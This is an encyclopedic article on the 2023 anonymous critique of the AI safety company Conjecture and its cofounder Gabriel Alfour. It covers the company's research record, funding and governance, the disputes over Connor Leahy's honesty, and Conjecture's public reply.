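# Criticisms of Conjecture and Gabriel Alfour, and their public replies

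## Conjecture, Gabriel Alfour and the 2023 critique

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. They feared that AI companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, before anyone had solved that problem. Leahy has warned for years that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could lead to human extinction.

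In June 2023 two anonymous authors published a long criticism of Conjecture, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. The authors also posted a copy on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. Much of the critique concerns Leahy, some concerns the company as a whole, and very little concerns Alfour by name.

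### The company

Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, according to *Conjecture* (2022), an entry in the EA Forum's reference pages. EleutherAI is a volunteer collective that builds and openly releases large language models. Leahy and Black had started it with Leo Gao in July 2020, at first to reproduce OpenAI's large language model GPT-3.

The critique dates Conjecture's founding to late 2021, when the team had four employees, while other accounts date it to 2022, when Leahy publicly announced the company. According to LinkedIn, at least 22 people worked there by June 2023, most of whom had joined in 2022. The company raised roughly $10 million that year, mainly from commercial investors, including former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency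 exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

From March to November 2022, Conjecture researched interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained neural network), conceptual questions about alignment, and epistemology. The critics understood that the output other safety researchers liked best was a theory of language models as "simulators", written by two people who shared the pseudonym janus and both left late in 2022. Conjecture also ran an incubator called Refine, led by Adam Shimi, which was meant to produce independent researchers with their own agendas but seems not to have done so. In London, the company was the fiscal sponsor for two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. Early in 2023 it released a transcription tool, Verbalize, and the critics guessed that about a third of the staff were then working on products.

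In November 2022 Conjecture shifted its research to a programme it called cognitive emulation. Many of its interpretability researchers left afterwards, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of its better-known work.

Leahy remained chief executive until 2026. In March of that year he announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a campaign group, as its US Director. As of December 2026, the critique's advice about jobs and funding at Conjecture therefore mostly no longer applies. Its charges about how Leahy deals with policymakers still matter, because ControlAI works with policymakers.

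### Secrecy, cognitive emulation and hits

Three ideas recur in the disputes about the company.

An infohazard is knowledge that does harm by spreading. Conjecture wrote an infohazard policy in its first months, and Leahy published it in July 2022, hoping other laboratories would adopt something similar. Under the policy, the company keeps research secret when publishing it might speed up dangerous AI. Projects run in separate compartments, so an employee may not know the details of a colleague's work, or even that it exists. Only the chief executive, as "appointed infohazard coordinator", has access to everything. Conjecture reported that many organisations had spoken well of the idea but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. Omega, the account through which the two critics post, pointed out in the discussion that the policy has no legal force, to the best of their knowledge,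 and lasts only as long as Conjecture's leadership wants it to.

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is Conjecture's research direction from late 2022. It aims to build systems of bounded ability that reason in human-like steps a person can follow, rather than systems that give good answers for reasons alien to us. It reminded the critics of process-based supervision, a training method in which the developer grades the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. They could say little more because Conjecture was withholding the details of its plan under its infohazard policy. Conjecture complained that its critics ignored its current work, and the critics replied that there was hardly anything public to engage with.

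Hits-based research means trying many risky ideas in the expectation that most will fail and a few will succeed well enough to make up for the rest. Venture capitalists invest on the same principle. Early failures are expected under this strategy, so they count for less against a hits-based group than against an ordinary one, but a group with no talent for finding hits would fail in the same way. The argument over Conjecture's research is mainly about how long to wait, and how much money should be spent, before drawing a conclusion.

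### Gabriel Alfour

Alfour has a background in theoretical computer science. According to the biography published with *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he developed a programming language straight out of university and founded a successful French cryptocurrency consultancy. This is presumably Marigold, the firm the 2023 critics identified him as chief executive of. Marigold had more than 30 people and did core infrastructure development for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

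Alfour had expected AI to speed up technological progress in general. Then he tried GPT-3 and became increasingly worried about catastrophe. He studied the field and joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy.

Alfour's reasons for worrying are somewhat unusual in AI safety, as he says himself. He told Greenberg that he had feared accelerating technology before he thought much about AI. He likes to draw a graph of the radius of the biggest bomb someone can build for under a million dollars, plotted over time. At some point the radius covers the whole Earth, and he is not sure our institutions could prevent a detonation. The bomb is a metaphor, and bioweapons would serve as well. In his view, AI makes matters worse by accelerating every technology at once, and autonomous AI agents add a further danger. When Greenberg asked whether AI was going to ruin everything, Alfour said that it most likely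 would, though people could do a lot to avoid it. He then talked mostly about how institutions decay and how people might build better ones.

Alfour was Conjecture's chief operating officer and Black its chief technology officer, according to Plural, an investment firm that backed the company through its partner Ian Hogarth. The same page describes both men as leading researchers in language model safety. Plural was describing its own investment, and the 2023 critics took nearly the opposite view of the leadership's research record. Conjecture replied to the critics in a letter signed "Conjecture C-Suite", which they printed in full. A chief operating officer would ordinarily belong to that group, but the letter names nobody, so it is safer to treat it as the company's reply than as Alfour's.

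Outside the company, Alfour has advised ControlAI. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes it as a non-profit that develops policy and legislation, runs campaigns, seeks to influence policymakers, and has drafted bills for the UK and the US. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive, and Shimi, who had run Refine, works there on policy. Miotti and Shimi wrote *The Compendium* (2024) with Alfour, Leahy and Chris Scammell. It is an online document arguing that the race to build AGI threatens human extinction. Alfour also writes a blog, Cognition Café. In July 2025, Clearer Thinking still gave him a Conjecture email address and listed him as an adviser to ControlAI. It is unclear whether he kept any post at Conjecture after Leahy's announcement of March 2026.

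### How Omega made the critique

One of the two authors is a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other is not technical but has experience in the EA community. They wrote that signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Their series was to cover safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, starting with Redwood Research and then Conjecture. Conjecture only just qualified, because the critics put its funding at roughly $10 million for 2022 and knew of no later round.

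Omega wrote the critique to help newcomers. They explained in the comments that people entering the field tend to choose employers by prominence and do not hear the criticism that might warn them off, because it circulates in private conversations.

Before publishing, the authors sent a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers. They had looked especially for reviewers likely to disagree with them, but the response to the post still surprised them. The non-technical author later reflected that the reviewers had shared much background knowledge with the authors that commenters lacked, and that the closing recommendations had struck commenters as very strong. This author therefore thought the post was both too long and too short.

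Conjecture's letter alleged that most of the post's content came from confidential discussions with grantmakers in August 2022. The authors denied this and said that over 90% of the post rested on public information and their own views. Readers can't use that figure to judge how much of the critique is verifiable, because the authors' views came partly from private conversations with Conjecture and other people in the field. The authors also conceded that when they were themselves the source for a point, they often could not say so because it might reveal who they were. Some of the gravest charges, about how Leahy and the company presented themselves to funders and governments, depend on sources who asked for confidentiality.

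*against anonymous hit pieces*, a response on the EA Forum, objected to the critics' anonymity. It accepted anonymity for whistleblowers and very sensitive subjects, but argued for a presumption that the accused may face their accuser, and called anonymous attacks on a group's character and competence an obvious vector for abuse. The objection has some force where the evidence is confidential, but much less where the critics quote Conjecture's own posts, which anyone can read. The response also overstated one of its examples. It referred to suggestions that an organisation should cease hiring, but the critics had proposed a freeze on junior hires and left room for a few senior ones.

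### Two published versions

On the EA Forum, the authors revised the critique in response to comments and logged the changes under the date of 16 June 2023. The LessWrong copy keeps the earlier wording. The most important difference is in the best-known recommendation. On LessWrong, the authors "would advise against working at Conjecture". In the revised EA Forum text, they generally recommend most other AI safety organisations above it, but add that Conjecture could be the best choice for a small fraction of people, namely those who are excited by CoEm, can work with little mentorship, and are confident of resisting any internal pressure to make AI more capable. Omega credited this change to the comment thread. The authors also removed a remark that Conjecture might plausibly do more harm than good.

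Some changes softened the critique, but at least one made it harsher. On LessWrong, the authors wrote that Conjecture's public research, taken together, might at best meet the standard of a workshop paper. In the revised text, they thought it would not.

Conjecture's letter responds to a draft of the critique. It objects to the phrases "low-integrity" and "rash behavior", which neither published version uses to describe Leahy. The authors said they made the tone more neutral after reading the letter, particularly in the section on him. Some of the company's complaints about tone therefore concern sentences that the public never saw.

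### What Omega recommended, and what it said of Alfour

The critique ended with four recommendations, in rough order of importance. The first was that job-seekers should generally prefer most other AI safety organisations or, in the LessWrong wording, should not work at Conjecture. The second was that Conjecture should take care in dealing with important outsiders, such as funders and policymakers, and represent its standing in the field accurately. The third was that it should receive no more funding until it had addressed the authors' key concerns, and that any EA money should depend on robust corporate governance. The fourth was that people in EA and AI safety should consider how far they wanted to legitimise the company, for example by giving it a table at career fairs or hosting its events. The authors did not want anyone to shun Conjecture, and thought people should keep reading its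 research if they found it worthwhile.

Hardly any of this criticism concerns Alfour. The section on character and trustworthiness is about Leahy, and so is the charge of contributing to race dynamics (the competition that pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care), which goes back to his part in EleutherAI. The authors are mostly favourable about Alfour. They write that he has the most relevant technical and scaling experience, because of Marigold. They also welcome public debates with Conjecture's staff, such as the one between Alfour and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and one of the researchers they most admire.

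The praise is limited, since part of it comes in a passage about how little experience the three founders had of scaling a research organisation, and Marigold was a software firm. The authors also count Alfour among the leaders with a thin record in alignment research. They complain that "Conjecture leadership" responds to criticism with many weak counter-arguments, and they exempt nobody, but they don't attribute any particular statement or act of that kind to Alfour.

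## Research output, growth and funding

Omega thought most of Conjecture's public research was poor. Much of the rest of their critique depends on that judgement, because if the results were weak, the company had hired too early and had little claim to more funding. Conjecture conceded part of this, and one outside researcher argued at length that the critics were judging the research by the wrong standard.

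### The case against the research

Conjecture's staff published small, frequent updates, which made their output hard to compare with that of other groups. Omega used the workshop paper as the standard. Researchers present these papers at side events of machine learning conferences, where reviewers ask for less novelty. Omega thought all of Conjecture's research put together fell below this standard. Omega also complained that posts did not state how confident their writers were or what sort of evidence they had, that observations were not tested in other settings, and that the evidence looked cherry-picked. Omega gave no example of cherry-picking, such as a result that Conjecture had seen and left out.

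Omega discussed three pieces of work they believed had excited Conjecture's leaders in the third quarter of 2022. One was janus's post on simulators. A language model learns to predict text, and janus argued that a large enough one is best understood as a simulator that can run many different characters or processes, called simulacra, depending on the prompt. Omega found this helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought most people working on language model alignment already had similar ideas. Omega also thought the post's bolder claims were not supported by rigorous argument or experiment.

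The polytope lens, by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, proposed an alternative to the neuron as the unit for interpreting what a network is doing. A single neuron is a poor unit because it often responds to several unrelated things. In many networks, the space of possible internal activity divides into flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and the network computes one simple linear function within each. The team proposed using these regions instead and found that they mixed unrelated things less than neurons did. Omega thought both this work and the simulators post were exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and little evidence.

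The last example was the infohazard policy. Omega compared it to how hedge funds and classified projects separate their teams, and said it might be a good policy but showed nothing about research ability.

Omega contrasted Conjecture with Redwood Research, a non-profit that had also mostly hired people new to machine learning research and, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, had received similar funding. Redwood had traced the parts of a small language model that predict who receives the drink in a sentence like "John gave a drink to". It had also developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by replacing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. Omega considered both pieces of work more novel and more rigorous than anything from Conjecture. They also preferred the exploratory work of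 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), particularly its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.

A commenter who had worked with the founders in the early days of EleutherAI shared the doubts about the research. They thought only a few posts, such as the polytope lens and one on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, had met the expected standard. The simulators idea dated back to at least mid-2021, before Conjecture existed, and the commenter thought another year of work had not made it technically adequate. The commenter also called Leahy a friend and rejected the attacks on his character, so hostility is unlikely to explain the criticism of the research.

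Other readers valued the simulators post far more highly. One called it the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. In a separate argument on LessWrong, a sceptic said that the post's concrete statements did not hold up under scrutiny. Zack M. Davis replied that "simulators" was perhaps the wrong word, but that the post captured the most surprising development of the past few years.

Omega also seem to have misreported the post, in a passage that accuses others of carelessness with evidence. They wrote that the post ends with speculative beliefs, for example that an AI which adopts the persona of a superintelligent AI will simply be superintelligent. A LessWrong commenter objected that the post does not end that way and never makes the claim. The commenter appears to be right, since the main text ends by looking ahead to further questions, and janus says explicitly that the model's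 power limits how capable a simulated agent can be.

### What Conjecture conceded

Leahy, Black, Alfour and Scammell criticised the company's research seven months before Omega did. In their November 2022 retrospective, *Conjecture*, they wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They called the practical usefulness of the polytope work negligible. They said they had spent months on the simulators post, which experienced researchers had not found helpful, and that their work on epistemology had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it.

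The letter to Omega went a little further and agreed that the research output "has been weak". But the two sides were using different standards, and a group can fail the founders' standard while meeting Omega's. The founders were asking whether they had brought a solution to alignment closer, a test that hardly any organisation in the field would pass. Omega were asking whether the work was competent by the standards of ordinary machine learning research.

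The founders thought they had spent too much effort on polish, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, and they promised to publish faster, including work that would sometimes be "stupid". Omega, by contrast, found the existing posts hard to follow and wanted internal peer review before publication. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported the founders' plan in a comment on the retrospective, because so many small experiments in his field never get written up. He also agreed that Conjecture had not yet touched the hard core of alignment. Ben Pace, who had hosted the team at his offices in California, said the team was more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected.

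### Hobbhahn, Shah and the hits-based defence

Marius Hobbhahn gave the fullest defence of the research. He said he had no stake in defending Conjecture, though two weeks earlier he had announced Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose founding team included Sharkey and other former Conjecture researchers. He argued that it makes little sense to criticise a hits-based group for its early output, and that outsiders should look at its research process instead. He said ARC's theory team had not achieved much in concrete terms either, but he believed in it because its way of working made sense. He thought Conjecture had reacted sensibly to a slow start by switching to research sprints of about two weeks and publishing its findings as preliminary.

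Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked how anyone could then make funding decisions, and whether funders would have to pay a stranger who claimed to be doing hits-based research. Shah thought a defender should give specific reasons to expect a hit from this particular team. Omega agreed and added that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone. They asked Hobbhahn at what point he would start to expect results, and he did not name one.

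He gave the kind of reasons Shah wanted. Conjecture's work on sparse coding, and on the singular value decomposition of a network's weights (a standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts), had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. He conceded that this work had been less influential than Redwood's causal scrubbing, but said about three people had done it in two weeks. Omega replied that the cost of unsuccessful projects has to count too, which is correct if the question is whether to fund the whole company. Hobbhahn thought only about eight people had worked on the public research, which would make the comparison with ARC's three theorists less lopsided than Omega supposed. But a funder also pays for the other staff.

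Hobbhahn initially said that advising people against working somewhere requires an extremely high bar of evidence. He changed his mind after Shah pointed out that nobody demands such evidence from a person who recommends an employer. He came to think that the advice against working at Conjecture was appropriate but should have been worded differently, with caveats for people who believed in cognitive emulation. He changed his view much less on judging research by its process, though he had always granted that output matters to some extent.

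### What became of sparse autoencoders

Omega's three examples all predate December 2022. That month, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report from Conjecture on sparse autoencoders. It is arguably Conjecture's most influential publication, but Omega listed it among the company's outputs without assessing it.

The method addresses the same problem as the polytope lens. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron has to serve several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network designed to separate these concepts. It takes a vector x of the first network's internal activity, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of f, so that only a few features are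 active at a time. Sharkey and his colleagues showed that the method could recover the known features of artificial data, and reported tentative results on a small language model.

Two independent researchers, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, posted replications in June 2023, the same month as the critique. In September, Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Riggs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and found features easier to interpret than those from earlier techniques. Sharkey was a co-author. Three months earlier, when Hobbhahn spoke of researchers who had changed direction, Omega had asked whether they had produced anything worth reading. This paper would have been a good example.

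Anthropic published its own results in October 2023 and extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models in 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large sparse autoencoders. Conjecture deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic's researchers had suggested this general approach in September 2022, before Conjecture's report, and would probably have pursued it anyway.

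The method's practical value is less clear than its influence. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly when the requests differed from the training examples. The team made the method a lower priority but still thought it useful for exploring what a model represents. That month Anthropic used a related method to trace some of the steps by which a model plans a rhyme or answers a question. By 2025 the method was useful for research but had not become the dependable safety tool many had hoped for.

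Hobbhahn's defence looks better in hindsight than it did in June 2023. The founders had written in their retrospective that the interpretability team had learned more in two months of fast sprints than in the previous six, and that results would follow within a month or so. One of those results mattered, but Conjecture was already moving to cognitive emulation, and the researchers behind the result left. If process is the right thing to judge, Conjecture's was not very good, because the company lost the people who had found a promising line of work.

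### What became of cognitive emulation

Conjecture wanted critics to judge it on cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour both signed the public proposal, as LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page records, so Alfour shares responsibility for this programme more directly than for the earlier research. They proposed to build systems whose abilities and limits developers could know in advance. These systems would rely as little as possible on large neural networks, and would use them inside a structure that people could follow. Such a system would be about as safe to use as a competent person, provided nobody pushed it far beyond human ability.

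The plan is difficult because nobody knows how to get human-level performance from parts that people understand. Readers asked for a concrete research path, the strategic assumptions behind the plan, and enough detail to judge whether it could work. Two LessWrong users, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, wrote a whole post of questions. According to Omega, Conjecture had not answered the requests in the comments by June 2023. Omega suggested that if secrecy was necessary, the company could show the details to a few trusted outside researchers. This was reasonable, because it would have addressed the infohazard concern and still let someone check the plan.

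In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap that recast cognitive emulation as "cognitive software", in which developers would build AI systems more the way engineers build ordinary programs. An undated company profile on the recruitment site Built In, titled *Conjecture*, describes cognitive emulation as an "alternative AI paradigm" and offers it to large businesses as a way to raise productivity. When Leahy announced the end of the project in March 2026, Conjecture had not, as far as is publicly known, released a system that reached human-level ability in the promised way, or an experiment showing that one was feasible. Some of the work may remain secret. But the letter had asked readers to look past the earlier output to this programme, and they had less of it to examine than they had of the interpretability research.

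### Hiring and departures

Omega argued that Conjecture had expanded before it had a promising research direction. Start-up founders often hear that they should stay small until they know what customers want, because a large team is harder to redirect and people defend their existing projects. Omega thought this advice applied even more strongly to alignment, where it is harder to tell whether an idea is working. Besides the freeze on junior hiring, they recommended a narrower focus and perhaps a smaller team. In the retrospective, the founders had admitted that they had made no meaningful progress on alignment, while also advertising more than nine open roles.

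One commenter replied that fast growth made sense if Conjecture wanted to stay slightly behind the state of the art, since that takes a lot of engineers. But the commenter worried that growing fast would weaken the company's culture of secrecy. Another thought the plan needed more people and money. These arguments assume that cognitive emulation was ready for a large engineering effort, which Conjecture never showed.

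The loss of janus, Sharkey and many of the other interpretability researchers is stronger evidence. When Omega said that the team lacked a senior technical expert, a commenter objected that it had Millidge, then learned that he had reportedly just left too. The commenter still thought it unfair to hold his departure against research done while he was there. That is true of the past work, but a job-seeker in 2023 needed to know who would be there to teach them. Both sides had only impressions of how well Conjecture would train new staff. Omega expected better mentorship at a university or on a machine learning team at a large technology company. Current and former staff told Hobbhahn they thought Conjecture prepared people better for an alignment career than a team at Google working on something else.

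Conjecture stopped growing. Omega attributed the 2023 slowdown mainly to a lack of money. The Built In profile lists 17 employees, compared with at least 22 in June 2023.

### Investors and control

The founders had first looked to the usual funders of alignment research. They wrote in the retrospective that this took up much of senior staff's time, and that they spent several months making the research easier for funders to read, which slowed the research. Omega understood that Conjecture had tried to raise a large second round from investors sympathetic to EA, that the round had largely failed, and that the company then turned to venture capital. In November 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed, the founders said they should have built products and approached venture investors sooner. They set up a separate product brand, Lemma Labs, and promised not to build models beyond the state of the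 art for the sake of products.

Pace thought selling products was potentially "the beginning of the end", because it might take three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and alignment would not be the company's focus during that time. Omega worried that if a product succeeded, a competitor could copy it using a stronger language model. Conjecture would then have to train a comparable model, and so join the race, or rent one from a leading AI company and help to fund that company. Omega saw no sign that Verbalize, the transcription tool, could avoid this problem, since several similar services already existed.

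It is hard to say how much pressure the investors would apply. Omega assumed that most of them cared little about alignment and cited Nat Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and favoured open-source release. Hobbhahn thought the investors he knew of were fairly sympathetic by the standards of venture capital, and his contacts at the company disagreed with Omega's sources about what Leahy had told them. Some public evidence supports Hobbhahn's view. Ian Hogarth, the partner through whom Plural invested, called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023. Conjecture also named Arthur Breitman among its backers at launch. Breitman co-founded Tezos, the cryptocurrency on which Alfour's firm Marigold worked, so he may have been backing a founder he already knew. Even sympathetic investors normally want a return, though, and later investors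 might have been less patient.

Omega understood that the founders held a majority of the votes and that venture investors owned about a third of the company, as in an ordinary start-up. Nobody outside could stop the founders from abandoning their safety commitments. As a remedy, Omega suggested "springing governance", in which voting power passes to an independent board when a trigger occurs, such as the company's valuation passing a set threshold or signs that AGI is near. The founders and investors keep their financial stakes. This is meant to settle who will be in charge before large profits make the question difficult.

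A LessWrong commenter asked why a change of board should make a company more robust, and Omega did not really explain. They said that OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, was better than Conjecture in this respect. In a note to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* they said the same of Anthropic, but admitted they knew too little to rank OpenAI and Anthropic against each other. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff and investors forced his return within days. An independent board with full legal authority may therefore be unable to use it. This weakens the case for Omega's remedy, but the founders' control of Conjecture was a real problem that the letter did not address.

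Omega saw a smaller conflict of interest in Conjecture's role as fiscal sponsor of MATS and ARENA. They were grateful for the support and expected the programmes to do good, but feared that participants would hesitate to criticise Conjecture or would end up working there. They asked that the programmes find a neutral sponsor or, failing that, that Conjecture adopt a clear legal separation and a conflict-of-interest policy.

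Omega also thought it likely that Conjecture's products would eventually stall and that the company would respond by scaling up its own language models, though they expected the danger to be much smaller than that from Anthropic. There is no public sign that Conjecture ever trained a frontier model. It continued to sell AI tools to businesses. Until the project ended, its founders appear to have kept their promise not to exceed the state of the art.

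## Conduct of the leadership and the dispute about honesty

Omega made four complaints about Leahy's character, listed in order of importance. The first was that he and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to outsiders, a claim that depends on confidential sources. The other three concern his part in race dynamics, an overstated result from 2019 and his changing views on releasing models. Readers can check most of the facts behind these three, but they are less damaging. Alfour entered the argument about honesty in October 2023, when he and Leahy accused much of the AI safety community of lying.

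### Leahy's record

In June 2019 Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced that he had replicated GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI was withholding. His model had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as OpenAI's largest, but it performed worse than the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many. Leahy later published a correction explaining that his code for measuring performance was faulty, he had mixed training data with test data, and he had tested the model only halfway through training. He wrote that he had got cold feet and "acted rashly". Omega thought even a partial replica was impressive for an undergraduate and gave him credit for admitting his mistakes. They still took the episode as a sign of poor rigour and said they had seen no dramatic change since. One corrected mistake from 2019 is weak evidence for that criticism, and they gave no later example of a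 technical result he had got wrong.

Leahy's views on releasing models changed more than once. In July 2019 he published his training code and some smaller models. He also meant to release his largest model, but others talked him out of it, and he held it back until a week after OpenAI released its largest that November. In June 2021, as part of EleutherAI, he argued that releasing large language models would help alignment research. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. That July, Leahy published Conjecture's infohazard policy, one of the most restrictive at any AI company.

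A commenter on the EA Forum objected that attacking people for changing their minds discourages them from doing so. Omega replied that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation, and suspected that he voiced whatever views his current circle rewarded. There was some new evidence, however. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that a smaller model trained on more data could beat much larger ones, which made small models look more dangerous to release. Conjecture alludes to this in its letter by calling the earlier releases "pre-Chinchilla". Omega also found Leahy's arguments for release plausible, and mainly faulted EleutherAI for not giving vetted researchers access first. Leahy's changes of position are weak evidence of bad character, but they were a fair reason to doubt that a secrecy policy kept at his discretion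 would last.

The charge about race dynamics also goes back to EleutherAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, presented itself as an AGI developer and raised $100 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as Omega understood it, recruited much of his first team there. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting both Stable Diffusion and a later language model. Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture. Several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

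The links are real, but their effect is harder to judge. A university group in Munich and the company Runway did much of the research behind Stable Diffusion, and Stability never became a leading developer of language models. EleutherAI's models also helped safety researchers, who used one to study how a network stores facts. Omega themselves thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

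Another worry was that, because only Leahy could see every project under the infohazard policy, employees might not be able to judge the company's strategy or notice that their own work was adding to the danger. Omega were unsure how serious this was in practice. Nathan Helm-Burger replied on LessWrong that Leahy had every selfish reason not to destroy the world, and said he trusted the heads of the largest AI companies for much the same reason. This doesn't answer the concern, because a well-meaning chief executive can still make a mistake, and under this policy nobody else in the company would have had enough information to catch it.

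### What investors, funders and officials heard

According to an experienced safety researcher who spoke to Omega, Leahy said he told investors that Conjecture was very interested in making products, even though its main focus was AI safety. Omega later said they had several sources, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. When Hobbhahn reported that staff remembered Leahy being very direct with investors about existential risk, Omega narrowed the charge, saying they had meant only that the pitch gave the impression of a company primarily about products, not that he hid his interest in alignment. That is a much milder accusation, since founders routinely stress different plans to different audiences.

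In November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added to the evidence under his own name. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (habryka and OliviaJ, 2023) is a public dialogue in which he and OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, discussed their distrust of the company. Habryka included an email he had sent in April to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. In it he wrote that an acquaintance had asked a senior person at Conjecture how the company planned to make money. The senior person replied that there was no plan, because AGI was so near that by the time investors noticed, everyone would be dead or nobody would care. The acquaintance suspected that this was untrue, since Conjecture did have a product. The story is second-hand and the senior person is unnamed, but it fits Omega's claim that Conjecture told people what it expected them to find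 compelling.

Habryka's other story about funding is stronger because he took part in the events. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he says that Leahy applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, for money for EleutherAI. The fund refused because the work looked mostly like capabilities research, but offered to consider alignment research by some of the same people. Leahy then told people around EleutherAI that Open Philanthropy, a much larger EA funder, had turned them down because it was not interested in early-stage alignment research, though Open Philanthropy had never evaluated the application. Habryka thought Leahy kept saying this for a long time after someone had corrected him. The claim may have begun as a mix-up, since one of the fund's members also worked at Open Philanthropy, but repeating it after a correction would be careless at best. Habryka said that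 none of his examples was "super bad".

The claim about governments is much weaker. Omega had heard that Conjecture presented its staff to officials as experts with stature in AI safety, "when in reality they are not". LessWrong user TurnTrout asked what this meant, and said it was worded as common knowledge but looked like Omega's personal judgement. Omega answered that they rated Conjecture's expertise below Redwood's, ARC's, and that of academic groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the alignment teams at the big companies, mainly because they considered its research poor.

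Erik, a researcher at CHAI, thought this was the wrong test. He said an expert who advises governments needs to have thought hard about the problem, know the range of opinion in the field and understand AI in general. Judging by Leahy's talks and podcasts, Erik thought Leahy met this standard decently, and that the number of people more expert than him was closer to ten than a hundred. He also saw little sense in ranking people by employer, since some CHAI researchers hardly think about safety. Erik said it would be bad if Conjecture presented controversial views to officials as agreed truths, but Omega did not seem to be alleging that. Omega replied that they had made a typo and had meant to compare Conjecture with alignment leaders and researchers at the other organisations. This left most of Erik's argument unanswered. Omega never reported what Conjecture had told any official, so their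 claim amounts to a low opinion of Conjecture's research and is not evidence that anybody misled a government.

### Conjecture's letter

Conjecture declined to answer Omega line by line. It called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not", and complained that it said nothing good about Leahy and held his admitted mistakes against him. Conjecture asked Omega to rewrite the post as a list of questions. Omega refused, but softened the tone and made it clearer that Leahy had corrected the GPT-2 claim himself. Both published versions praise his drive, his willingness to reconsider and his public advocacy for safety. Some readers still sided with Conjecture. One LessWrong commenter summarized the critique in twelve points and thought only three deserved the space, none of them an accusation of dishonesty. These were that the owners could overturn the infohazard policy, that the company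 was growing fast, and that its plan for balancing profit and safety was unclear.

The letter's most specific complaint was about confidentiality. In August 2022 Conjecture had discussed its strategy in a Slack channel with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 regrantors, people the fund had given budgets to make grants. Conjecture alleged that most of the post came from this channel, that Omega had used the material selectively, and that much of it was out of date. Either someone had leaked the material or one of the authors had been in the channel. Omega denied that most of the post came from there, and the many public sources in the post support the denial. But Omega identified two passages that Conjecture might have had in mind. They removed the one on Conjecture's original research priorities and cut the figures from the one on its growth plans. They said the claims about misrepresentation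 came from elsewhere. They did not say whether either author had been in the channel, so Conjecture's complaint about a breach of confidence remains partly unanswered.

Conjecture said it would happily publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed, and offered a detailed reply only if Omega reframed the post. Omega encouraged it to share its past plans. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Conjecture published the discussion or sent a point-by-point reply. It could have published its own side of the discussion without anyone's consent, which would have let readers see whether Omega had been selective.

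The letter also mentioned a standing offer to debate anyone in public, and proposed that all AI organisations answer a questionnaire about their plans. Omega said that they and many others who had given Conjecture feedback had no time for a public debate. A debate would also have been awkward for two people who wished to stay anonymous. Nor did the offer address their complaint that people who criticised Conjecture in private met defensiveness, weak counter-arguments and hints about their motives. Conjecture acknowledged that it sometimes declined private debates with people who would not go on the record, and thought this might explain its reputation, but Omega said it did not.

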